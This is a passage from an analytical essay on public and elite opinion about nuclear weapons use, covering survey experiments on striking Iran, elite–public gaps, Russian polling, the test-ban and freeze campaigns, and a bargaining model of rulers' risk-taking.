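| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 56% | about 60% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | fewer than half | about 60% |
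| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% | at least 59% |

The two attacks that kill 100,000 people differ only in the weapon, so comparing them isolates the taboo. The share of people who preferred the attack was 11 percentage points lower when it was nuclear. People therefore had some aversion to the weapon itself, but too little to turn a majority against using it. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, part of the later debate over their study, Sagan and Valentino call the public's commitment to sparing civilians "shallow".

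Multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty reduced the share who preferred the nuclear attack, but approval hardly changed. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported Sagan telling an audience that the difference in approval was not statistically significant. Some people who would not have chosen to kill two million civilians were evidently ready to back a president who did. Citizens who would have voted against an attack may therefore not punish a president for ordering it, so their opposition might not stop a strike.

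Sagan and Valentino also tested a version in which the United States could end the war by letting Ayatollah Khamenei stay on as a spiritual leader, without political power and with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. They modelled the deal on the concession that let Japan keep its emperor. In this version, 41.1% chose the deal, 40.3% still preferred the nuclear attack, and fewer than a fifth chose the ground war. Preble sees a hunger for vengeance in this result, because two in five chose to kill 100,000 civilians when they could have had peace without killing anyone.

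Other answers support him. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that supporters of the death penalty, Republicans and older people were more likely to support the strike. A large majority of those who favoured the strike held the Iranian people partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government, and one respondent, asked to explain, wrote "Kill the cockroaches".

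The same Americans might have seemed much less willing to use nuclear weapons in an ordinary poll. When a 2015 poll repeated *Fortune*'s 1945 question, only 28.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs on Japan and 2.9% wanted to drop more, while 31.6% preferred a demonstration. People judging a past war do not have to give anything up to favor restraint.

### How far the American death toll moves people

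*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used the same story but gave different groups different forecasts of how many soldiers would die if the ground war continued. The respondents were American adults recruited in September 2024 through Prolific, a company that pays people to take online surveys. In the version with the lowest forecast, the president could save 100 soldiers by dropping one large nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. More than a fifth of respondents chose to do it. When the forecast was 40,000 soldiers, 50% chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 35.9% chose one that would kill two million.

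A month later the researchers added a version that described political opposition to the war but gave no figure for American deaths. About one person in seven still chose the bomb. Across all versions, 2,957 people took part.

Even with 40,000 soldiers at stake, support did not reach the 56% that Sagan and Valentino had found with 20,000. Opinion may have changed since 2015, but the difference may also come from the sample, because the later one consisted of paid volunteers and was designed to include equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

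The study also tested how the list of options affects the choice. One set of respondents first chose between the ground war and a strike that would kill two million people, and 27.6% picked the strike. The researchers then added a second possible target in the same city, where the bomb would kill 100,000. Total support for a nuclear attack rose to 40%. Some increase was expected, but 40% is well above the 31.6% who chose the smaller strike when it was the only one offered. The smaller strike apparently looked more acceptable beside the larger one. A president, who depends on the military for a list of options, could be open to the same effect, although the study did not test presidents.

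When the smaller strike was the only one on offer, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats chose it. The researchers attribute most of this gap to "punitiveness", which they measured by counting how many of eight views a person held. Among the most punitive people, 46.7% of Democrats and 46.9% of Republicans chose the strike. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the eight views include opposition to gun control, to abortion and to illegal immigration, which come close to defining party in the United States, and because only 13 Republicans in that comparison scored low on punitiveness.

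Women supported the nuclear strikes more than men did in every version that gave a number of American deaths, and less than men in the version that gave none. Polls about Hiroshima have found more support among men. Sagan had found a similar result to the new one in 2015 and suggested that women are more protective of their own side's soldiers. Women's higher support when American deaths were given is consistent with that explanation, but it is also a reason not to predict how any group would vote on a strike from its general views on war.

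Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), ran an experiment in four countries and found Israelis the most willing to use them and the British the least, with the French and Americans about level in between. In all four, a majority or nearly a majority would support nuclear use if it worked better than conventional weapons. Support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose, which is a little more hopeful than the 2017 results, where approval stayed flat. Respondents were still weighing costs and benefits, however, and few ruled out nuclear weapons altogether.

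### Reminding people of the law, the victims and the future

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) made the main challenge to these results in *The Stopping Power of Norms*. They suspected that the original experiment had produced some of the bloodthirstiness it found by offering two terrible options and not mentioning law or morality. They repeated the version with conventional bombing with 2,500 Americans, so their results are better evidence about attitudes toward killing civilians than about the nuclear taboo.

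OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that 57% leaned towards the strike when asked with the original wording. Support was 46% in a group that had first answered a question about whether attacking civilians is wrong, and 34% in a group that could say in their own words what they would do as president. Nearly half of this last group rejected both options and proposed alternatives such as negotiating, withdrawing or bombing only military targets.

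Both changes are large enough to turn a majority into a minority. The gap by legal knowledge was even larger, with 45% of people who knew that attacking civilians is illegal choosing the strike, compared with 72% of those who did not know. But this knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who know the laws of war may differ in many other ways. The 11-point effect of the ethics question is therefore better evidence that norms restrain people than the 27-point gap.

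The influence can also run in the other direction. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen asked whether surveys of this kind change people's understanding of the law. UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran* reports that people who read the Iran story first were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. A real war in which soldiers died could presumably have a larger effect than a few minutes spent reading an invented news story.

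Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells tried a different reminder in *Still Taboo?* (2021). The original story gives the number of dead but says little about how they died. Koch and Wells gave people vivid descriptions of what a nuclear explosion leaves behind, and fewer people then preferred or approved of nuclear use, according to the review by Smetana and colleagues.

In a real crisis, people would hear such reminders alongside arguments for the strike. Sagan and Valentino tested this in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025) by pairing messages against nuclear use with messages for it. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects than a warning that American use might set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons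 against the United States or its allies. That warning still lowered support after people had read the counterargument.

The 2025 result weakens Carpenter and Montgomery's forecast that most Americans would oppose such an attack once public debate turned to the Geneva Conventions, but it doesn't overturn their finding that many people want neither option. The argument that held up resembles the one Franck's group made in 1945 and appeals to self-interest as much as to conscience.

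Self-interest may also explain why support falls when the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In these scenarios, Iran has no nuclear weapons. Experiments by Sukin found low support for nuclear strikes on North Korea among Americans and South Koreans. Experiments by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found the same in both groups and among Japanese people. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he would not apply the Iran findings directly to North Korea. Writing in Lawfare, Joshua Schwartz describes experiments in the United States and India in which between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use against targets without nuclear weapons, even when a foreign country carried it out.

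Herzog, Sukin and Rodriguez surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found that many support both nuclear deterrence and disarmament (survey introduced in Herzog, 2026, *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*). They argue that this is less contradictory than it sounds, since a person can want the weapons gone and still think that they prevent war for as long as others have them. In a referendum, a proposal to keep a nuclear deterrent and a proposal to abolish nuclear weapons might therefore both pass.

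### From an invented war to a real one

Sagan and Valentino acknowledged that a thought experiment cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. They concluded that their test was conservative because real anger and fear would push support higher. That is plausible, given the 85% approval of the atomic bombings in August 1945. But Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these scenarios also lack real political stakes and context, and they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 campaign. The military chiefs in the Iran story also take no side, whereas in a real crisis former officials, allies and bishops would all be giving their views on television.

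Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, go further and call this whole body of survey research theoretically problematic. The more practical worry is that respondents have to accept the story's premises that a single bomb will end the war, that the army will otherwise lose exactly 20,000 soldiers, and that the only alternative is to march on Tehran. Officials in 1945 had no such certainty, and a citizen who doubted any of these claims could not say so on the questionnaire.

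YouGov's *US war with Iran remains unpopular* (2026) found in early April, while the United States was at war with Iran, that 34% of Americans supported the war and 53% opposed it. In March, 62% opposed sending ground troops and only 27% trusted President Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone too far*. *War with No Rally* (2026) examines why Trump did not get the rise in support that presidents often get when a war starts. His approval began falling again in late July, after heavier strikes by both sides killed several Americans.

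None of these polls asked whether people would use a nuclear weapon to save American soldiers, so they do not refute the experiments. The war in the experiments also begins with an Iranian attack and a declaration of war, and has already killed thousands of Americans. Preble warned in 2017 that Americans might be much less willing to strike if their own government had started the fighting. The polls do suggest that most people would have objected long before they reached the choice in the questionnaire. A public that opposes sending an army is unlikely to have to choose between using the army and using a nuclear weapon, unless its leaders go to war despite that opposition.

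The experiments are therefore most useful for comparing conditions. In studies with different samples and in different countries, people become more willing to use nuclear weapons when more of their own soldiers are at risk or when the weapon works better, and less willing if they think about law, victims or precedent beforehand. The headline figure of 60% is much less useful for predicting a real vote. Carpenter and Montgomery's evidence suggests that voters could choose bombing if the only other option were invasion, but reject it if they could also choose negotiation.

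### What officials say

Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran the same kind of experiment on citizens and on people close to the real decisions. He tested one sample of the American public before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then another sample of the public and a group of American military officers and strategists after it. He registered his design in advance so that he could not choose the most flattering analysis later. The public was willing to support nuclear use, but the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant.

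European research has also found gaps. Smetana and Onderčo's *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons* (2022) compared German members of parliament with citizens. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (2024) found substantial differences between British parliamentarians and citizens over both nuclear and chemical weapons. The difference over chemical weapons suggests that nuclear strategy and its jargon are not the only cause of the gap.

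Reid Pauly's *Would US Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines records of Cold War games in which American officials acted out international crises. The officials tended to resist recommending nuclear strikes. A war game is probably closer to a real decision than a questionnaire is, since players argue with colleagues and have to deal with an opponent's response. But no one dies in a game, and players who order a nuclear strike have to justify it to their colleagues the next morning, so the pressure to look sensible may be stronger than in a real emergency.

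People further down the chain of command are divided. *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran* (Carpenter, 2025) describes a 2024 survey in which about half of the Americans with military training said they would obey an order to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. More than a third said they would refuse. Another 15% or so gave their own answers, mostly that they would disobey, resign or demand an explanation. When the question was repeated in June 2025, the share willing to obey was five points lower. The article gives no sample sizes, and people face no penalty for refusing in a survey. Major Hering's discharge also suggests that those who would refuse may not be in a position to launch the weapons.

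### When both groups react alike

In a large study that seems at first to contradict these findings, Joshua Kertzer concluded that elites and the public mostly react alike. He collected experiments that researchers had run on both groups, on many political subjects, and tested whether the same change in a story moved the two groups by different amounts. Of 162 comparisons, 39 showed a statistically significant difference. But 162 tests at the usual standard should produce about eight false alarms, and after a correction for this, only 19 of the comparisons (11.7%) still showed a significant difference.

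This is compatible with Logan's finding, because two groups can react in the same way and still disagree. Suppose a higher forecast of American deaths raises support for a strike from 40% to 50% among citizens and from 10% to 20% among officers. Kertzer's method would record no difference between the groups, because support rose by ten points in both. But citizens would be evenly split on the strike, while officers would oppose it by four to one.

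Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, checked the calculation and found a further reason for caution. After they dropped 23 comparisons that did not belong, such as placebos, and merged similar ones, elites and the public differed significantly in 21 of 90 comparisons (23%). But of the 139 treatments they had kept, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the two will appear to react alike.

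Among the treatments that affected the public, elites and the public differed 43% of the time, and among those that affected elites, 63% of the time. These shares probably exaggerate the difference, because selecting cases where one group reacted strongly includes some where its reaction was large by chance, and the other group will seldom have had the same chance result. But many of the elite samples were small, which makes real differences hard to detect. The replication does not overturn Kertzer's basic count, but it makes the conclusion that elites and the public are "mostly alike" much less secure than the original 162 comparisons suggested.

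Kertzer also compared opinions directly, using 1,504 foreign-policy questions put to both American leaders and the public between 1975 and 2018, with answers from 5,741 leaders and 20,479 citizens. In some years the two groups' views were only weakly correlated across questions, with a correlation of 0.38 in 2016. A correlation of 1 would mean that one group's answers could be predicted perfectly from the other's. After he adjusted for demographic make-up, the yearly correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of what looks like an elite outlook may therefore come from elites' demographics. But here again, a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent gap between the groups. If leaders were 20 points less willing than citizens to use force on every question, the correlation would still be perfect.

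### Why officials might hold back

Demographics are unlikely to explain senior officers' restraint on nuclear weapons in particular. Officers are older than the average citizen, and in the 2015 Iran experiment older people were more willing to use the bomb, which should make officers more hawkish than the public. Officers are also mostly men, and women in the experiment were at least as willing as men to use the bomb, which should slightly reduce that difference. Education could still matter.

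Knowledge is a better-supported explanation for the gap between citizens and officers. Logan found that citizens who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about them, answered more like the officers. But people who choose to read about nuclear war may have been uneasy about it from the start. Experiments that gave information to participants at random partly address this problem. Koch and Wells lowered support for nuclear use by describing the aftermath, and Sagan and Valentino lowered it with the warning about precedent, which any strategist would already know. The Chicago poll of 1945 also fits this explanation. Knowledge probably explains some of the gap, and if so, citizens who had time to learn might move closer to the officers' views.

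Selection effects are harder to rule out. Armed forces promote people over decades and may favour those who are calm or conventional. Officers who agree to answer an academic's questions may also be more reflective than those who decline. Professionals also know which answer their profession expects. Public pressure may weaken officials' restraint, since Smetana and colleagues found them more willing to back nuclear first use after reading that the public strongly supported it.

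Whatever the cause, the average officer or strategist shows restraint, but under sole authority the president alone decides. The officers in Logan's sample would advise him or pass on his order. He is elected, and need not share the habits of a profession he never joined. He may be more cautious than his generals, as Truman came to be, or closer to the voter who wanted to teach Iran a lesson.

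## How leaders and public opinion influence each other

Presidents usually see polls before they make a major decision, and most citizens hear what the president thinks before they form their own view. Political scientists call information about leaders' views an elite cue when it shifts citizens' opinions, and information about citizens' views a public cue when it shifts leaders' opinions. Both kinds of cue complicate the counterfactual test. If citizens favour a strike only because their government has spent months talking about one, a vote would mostly reflect the government's own opinion. If leaders hold back because they expect voters to object, citizens have some control over nuclear weapons even though they never vote on using them.

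### How officials shape what citizens think

Elite cues should work best where people know little. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2025) argue in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* that arms control is such a subject, because the treaties are complex and technical. In a survey of 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), respondents in all five countries reported rather limited knowledge of arms control. Someone who has never read a treaty may rely on a simple idea, such as that the other side always cheats. On this theory, politicians and experts can sway opinion by fitting their messages to such ideas. The three researchers tested the theory with an experiment in the United States and Britain.

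A similar experiment suggests that this influence has limits. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, tested the American government's criticisms of the 2017 treaty that bans the possession of nuclear weapons. Among 1,219 Americans, reading the criticisms increased opposition to the treaty, especially when the criticisms raised specific security problems. But neither the criticisms nor information about what other people thought did much to change how people felt about nuclear weapons themselves. Poll answers about a particular treaty may therefore reflect the most recent message people heard, and be easier for officials to change than answers about whether the world would be better without nuclear weapons.

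The effect of a message also depends on who delivers it. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, found that on some international issues any message could shift opinion, even one from an unnamed expert or an expert on the opposing side. On others, only messages attributed to a political party made a difference. A president therefore has less influence when rivals speak up.

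Officials can also shape opinion by controlling information. When reports of deaths from radiation began to come out of Japan in the months after the war, the War Department and General Groves ran a long public relations effort to play them down. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) thinks they feared that people would class the bomb with poison gas, which Roosevelt had publicly condemned in 1943. Radiation did not become a major public issue in the United States until the 1950s, so Americans who approved of the bomb in the late 1940s were judging a weapon whose effects their government had played down. The effort can't explain the 85% approval of August 1945, which came before it. It also only partly succeeded, because journalists reported from Japan and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned to alert the public, as the sociologist David Meyer describes.

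### Nuclear threats on Russian television

Russia has been a larger and harsher test of elite cues since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its politicians and television commentators have talked about nuclear strikes almost routinely, and most Russians get their news from state-dominated television. In an experiment a year before the invasion, Krishnarajan and Tolstrup (2023) found that official messages moved Russian opinion (*Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion*).

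The public seems to have been harder to persuade about nuclear weapons. For *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smetana and Onderco (2024) worked with the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, to survey a representative sample of 1,600 people in June 2024. In one scenario, Russia was losing a war in the Baltics and could avert defeat with a limited nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland. Only 29% agreed with the strike, compared with 28% in 2021. In another scenario, 72% rejected a strike on a military target in Ukraine, even though Russia would otherwise lose Crimea. NATO has no duty to defend Ukraine, so fear of NATO's retaliation is probably not the only reason respondents were reluctant. The mildest option, a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea, had 36% support.

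The rhetoric may have had an effect even though answers stayed stable between 2021 and 2024. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, which summarises the full study, suggests that two effects may have cancelled out. Constant talk of nuclear use may have made it seem more normal while also making people more worried about retaliation. Comparing the two years cannot separate these effects, because there is no comparable group of Russians who went through the war without the threats.

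Two surveys three years apart can also miss changes in between. Levada regularly asks a simpler question, whether Russia's use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine could be justified. The share answering yes rose from 29% in April 2023 to 34% in July 2024 and 39% that November, according to Free Russia Forum's *Nearly 40% of Russians approved of a nuclear strike on Ukraine* (2024). Alexei Levinson of the Levada Center blamed the rise on the leadership's "scary talk" about nuclear weapons. But the United States had also just allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia, so people may have been reacting to the war as well as to the talk. Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that the share fell to 24% by June 2025 and was 29% in June 2026, when 60% said that nuclear use could not be justified.

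Russians may not tell pollsters what they think. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, tested this with a list experiment. Respondents say how many items on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some see a list that includes support for the war, and others see the same list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who support the war, without anyone having to reveal their own view. Chapkovski and Schaub concluded that a significant percentage of Russians were probably hiding their true opinions. If frightened people lean towards what they take to be the official line, opposition to a nuclear strike may be higher than the polls show.

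Even the Russian government pays attention to public opinion. The Kremlin often polls the public, and Smetana and Onderco think Putin delayed mobilising more soldiers in 2022 mainly because he feared a backlash.

### What officials do when they see a poll

It is hard to prove that public opinion caused any one decision, such as Putin's delay, so Smetana and colleagues tested the effect of public cues with an experiment. Between October 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 103 members of the British parliament and 826 government employees in policy roles, 420 of them American and 406 British. Each participant imagined being national security adviser to the president or prime minister and read a mock secret intelligence memorandum.

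In the main scenario, the president or prime minister has publicly threatened Iran with a nuclear response if it uses chemical weapons. Iran attacks military bases with nerve agents anyway, killing at least 4,700 of the leader's troops and 6,100 local civilians. The leader can respond with a few nuclear missiles or many conventional ones. The nuclear missiles have a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, while the conventional ones have a moderate chance but would do less damage to the surrounding area. The government is divided. One group of respondents read that 81% of the public would support a nuclear response, and another read that 81% would oppose it.

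In a second scenario, India and Pakistan were at war, Pakistan had already used nuclear weapons, and a poll described Indian opinion. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of respondents when the public opposed a nuclear strike, then the share when the public supported one.

| Respondents | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Thought their own leader would probably prefer one | Thought India's leader would probably prefer to strike Pakistan |
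|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% → 57% | 48% → 67% | 61% → 82% |
| UK government employees | 26% → 42% | 37% → 59% | 58% → 83% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% → 35% | 23% → 36% | 64% → 77% |

The poll clearly affected advice about Iran among both groups of employees. Among parliamentarians, the effect narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = .054), which means that if the poll had no real effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 5% of the time. Each group had only about fifty parliamentarians, so a difference of 16 points is about eight people. The small sample is the most likely reason the effect missed significance, since it was as large as among the British employees.

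Some employees read no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups. Public opposition therefore seems to restrain officials, just as public support encourages them. Respondents also expected their leader to be more willing to use nuclear weapons than they were. An official who believes this might look for allies against a strike as soon as a hawkish poll comes out, even if the poll has not changed the official's mind.

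Public opinion had less influence on retaliation. In a third scenario, North Korea had fired nuclear missiles at the South Korean port of Busan and at an American or British aircraft carrier group. Public support raised the share who would advise a nuclear response by only 9 to 11 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant only among the British government employees, according to the paper's introduction and discussion and Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). A misprint in the paper's results section leaves it unclear there which sample is meant.

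Earlier experiments on conventional force found effects of a similar size. Public support raised backing for military action by 16 points among members of Israel's parliament, 19 points among British parliamentarians and 15 points among American officers. Four separate studies are unlikely to have all found this by chance.

Few, if any, of these respondents are close to a real nuclear decision. Backbench members of parliament do not advise on nuclear strikes, and the employees signed up through the paid-survey company Prolific. Unlike most survey respondents, they know how policy is made, but a real national security adviser would have spent years on such questions and would hear from generals and allies as well as pollsters. A poll also stands out more in a short memorandum than it would in a week of crisis meetings. The design compares overwhelming support with overwhelming opposition.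 Real opinion seldom moves that far, so a real poll would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers also had the leader make a public threat first, because they expected opinion to matter most when a leader would lose face by backing down.

The results give governments a reason to build public support in advance, because it could make their nuclear threats more believable abroad. Smetana and colleagues mention a NATO campaign to "raise the nuclear IQ" of its citizens, and Russian threats that appeared only in Russian-language media and may have had the same purpose. Officials who later feel encouraged by a poll to act may be responding to opinions that their own messages helped shape.

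### Did opinion hold American leaders back?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the best-known historical case that moral belief restrained the use of nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argued that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation for why nobody has used them since 1945. The United States was the only country that had them until 1949, and it later fought enemies that had none. She attributes much of the restraint to the nuclear taboo, by which she means a moral belief about first use rather than non-use itself.

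In her 2005 article, Tannenwald describes four ways the taboo against using nuclear weapons grew. Citizens and campaigners put pressure on governments, states tried to discredit their rivals' weapons, some leaders had moral or practical doubts of their own, and each year without nuclear use made later use harder to justify. Only the first is public influence on leaders, and she places it mainly in the 1950s and later, because Americans were not much troubled by the bomb in the first years after the Second World War.

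Tannenwald's best evidence that American leaders did not invent the nuclear taboo for their own convenience is that they tried to get rid of it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council in February 1953 that "we should break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, according to a record that *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* quotes. That October he said that "somehow or other" the government must remove the taboo, a remark that opens Tannenwald's chapter *The Korean War* (2009). Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would come to accept nuclear weapons.

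Dulles wanted nuclear weapons to become usable, but he did not manage it. At a later meeting, according to minutes quoted by History News Network, he argued against using them because the world would see the United States "as a ruthless military power". Given his aim, and because he was speaking in private, he had little reason to invent this obstacle, although he may have exaggerated it to win an argument with the Defense Department.

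However, he was worried about world opinion, meaning opinion in allied and neutral countries, whose citizens had no vote in American elections. American voters restrained leaders less, at least at first. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* reports that a majority of Americans supported using atomic weapons in Korea in November 1951. Truman did not use them there, so he was more cautious than the public. Other explanations for his decision include a small stockpile that the military wanted to keep for a war in Europe, a shortage of good targets and fear of what the Soviet Union might do.

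Pressure that seems to come from ordinary people may also begin with another government. In 1950, the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, which 500 million people reportedly signed. The petition served the Soviet strategy of discrediting American weapons while the Soviet Union built its own, though Tannenwald thinks it also had real popular appeal.

### The campaign against atmospheric testing

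Public alarm grew when fallout from nuclear tests began to appear in food. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and, in 1959, the discovery of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in wheat and milk. Scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukaemia and genetic damage, and thousands of other scientists signed Pauling's petition to end testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

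The treaty's terms are good evidence that the campaign influenced it. Governments banned the tests that contaminated milk but still allowed underground tests. If they had cared only about slowing the arms race, they would have had more reason to ban underground tests too.

But the same terms have other explanations. A country can detect atmospheric tests from a distance, whereas a ban on underground tests would have required inspections that the two sides could not agree on. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders into looking for an agreement, and both hoped to make it harder for China to build a bomb. Public pressure probably explains why governments wanted some kind of ban, but the campaign had been going on for years, so the crisis probably better explains why they agreed on one in 1963.

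Even then, President Kennedy helped build public support for this treaty. Letters to Congress were heavily against it at first. Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it, and by September polls showed about four in five Americans in favour. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Boyer describes how activism then faded, although the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. By ending the fallout, leaders had removed most people's main reason for objecting to the tests.

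### The nuclear freeze

The next large American campaign had a broader aim. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their arsenals by halting the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, with checks on both sides. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, marched in New York for disarmament. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. The results were not binding, and supporting a mutual freeze required no sacrifice from voters, but this was a rare case in which millions of citizens voted on nuclear policy.

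Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, yet his policy softened while the campaign was at its height. In April 1982 he began to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and talks with Moscow on reducing long-range weapons opened in June. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983. Congress later limited the number of new MX missiles to 50, half what Reagan had requested.

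Reagan may have been moving that way already. He had long been horrified by nuclear war, and the cost of the MX and doubts about where to base it gave Congress other reasons to cut it. Huge demonstrations in Europe did not stop NATO from starting to install new American missiles there in late 1983. A year later, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and the freeze never became policy. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow and made concessions his predecessors had refused. The campaign had a clearer effect on what Reagan said and what Congress would fund than on the size of the arsenals.

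Wide support has even less effect without a campaign behind it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports a poll in which 91% of Americans, including 89% of Trump voters, favoured a cap on those arsenals. NTI campaigns for arms control and helped commission the poll, so it may overstate support, but even if the real majority was much smaller, it did not get the cap it favoured. Few Americans choose a president on this issue, so leaders risked little by ignoring public opinion.

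### Bargaining with insiders

Elizabeth Saunders, who earlier studied elite cues with Guisinger, offers a broader explanation in *The Insiders' Game* (2024). She argues that democratic leaders deciding on war bargain mainly with other elites (legislators, military commanders and senior officials). These people can block a policy, resign in protest or tell the public that something has gone wrong. A president who keeps their support can usually also keep public attention low. On this view, voters matter mostly because a discontented insider can alert them.

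Saunders argues that such bargaining can draw presidents with a dovish reputation into wars they would have preferred to avoid, because they have to make concessions to hawkish insiders, and that hawkish presidents face less resistance when they start a war.

Parts of the nuclear record fit her account well, including Truman's reported bargain with the military over MacArthur. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs a large programme of underground tests to win their consent to the test-ban treaty, and that promise helps explain why testing continued on such a scale. In the early 1980s, the freeze movement had most effect where members of Congress could use it in their own dispute with Reagan over missiles.

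Her account explains the years before 1963 less well. Insiders had no obvious reason of their own to worry about strontium in milk, and Dulles, who complained about world opinion, would gladly have ignored it. Most of her evidence also comes from conventional wars, in which a president needs the cooperation of commanders and Congress for years. A president has sole authority to launch a nuclear strike and so needs far less of their cooperation.

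The experiment by Smetana and colleagues is compatible with both views. Respondents read that the government was divided over how to respond to Iran, and a poll may well decide the matter when insiders disagree. A better test would tell respondents that the cabinet and military were united against the strike but the public demanded it.

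## Why rulers take risks that others bear

A ruler and a citizen can agree on every fact about a risky policy and still disagree about whether to try it, because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. Economists call this an agency problem, and Jackson and Morelli built a theory of war on it in *Political Bias and War*. A much simpler version of their idea helps explain when rulers will be more reckless than the people they rule and when they will be more cautious.

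### A gamble with unequal stakes

Suppose that a policy brings the average citizen a gain of G with probability p, and otherwise costs her L. This is a simplification, since it leaves out how an enemy might respond and assumes that everyone agrees on p. On average she comes out ahead if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so she accepts the gamble if

p/(1 − p) > L/G.

The ruler gets a times the average gain and bears c times the average loss. He accepts if

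p/(1 − p) > (c/a)(L/G).

The table gives the result when the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 4.

| Who decides | a/c | Accepts if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizen | 1 | 0.80 |
| Ruler who takes much of the gain and bears little of the loss | 5 | 0.44 |
| Ruler who would lose office or his life if the gamble failed | 0.5 | 0.89 |

If the chance of success is 0.6, the first ruler goes ahead, although the average citizen can expect to lose 1. If the chance is 0.85, the second ruler refuses, although the average citizen could expect to gain 0.25. The same reasoning predicts recklessness in some elites and restraint in others. Privilege alone doesn't produce either, because a ruler with ten times the average gain and ten times the average loss would make the same choice as the citizen.

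Judging a gamble by its effect on the average citizen can also be misleading. Suppose everyone shares the gain but the whole loss falls on one tenth of the population, who would each lose 40. The other nine tenths risk nothing, so they would vote for the gamble whatever the odds, imposing the risk on the minority as a reckless ruler imposes it on his subjects.

### Two leaders bargaining

Jackson and Morelli's own model has two countries. They define a leader's "political bias" as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country has at risk, which corresponds to a/c. For example, two equally rich countries might have equal chances of winning a war that costs each of them 10% of its wealth and gives the winner 40% of the loser's. Each country's expected gain from victory would be 20% of its wealth, and its expected loss from the cost of fighting and possible defeat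 would be 30%. A leader would want this war only if his bias were above 1.5.

Even then the other side could offer him money or territory to stay at peace. If both sides can rely on the deal, a bargain is always available when the product of their biases is at most 1. A leader with a bias of 2 can therefore settle with one whose bias is 0.5. In the example, two leaders with biases of 2 cannot settle, because any payment large enough to satisfy one would cost the other more than he expects to lose by fighting. If neither side can trust the other to keep its word, even two unbiased leaders may go to war.

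The model also implies that citizens can be partly responsible for a leader's recklessness. They may do better by choosing a biased leader, because a rival will pay more to someone who seems eager to fight. Jackson and Morelli find that when countries can make such payments, at least one of them will choose a leader of this kind. If its citizens have misjudged the rival's strength, their choice can lead to a war they did not want.

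### Who keeps a ruler in power

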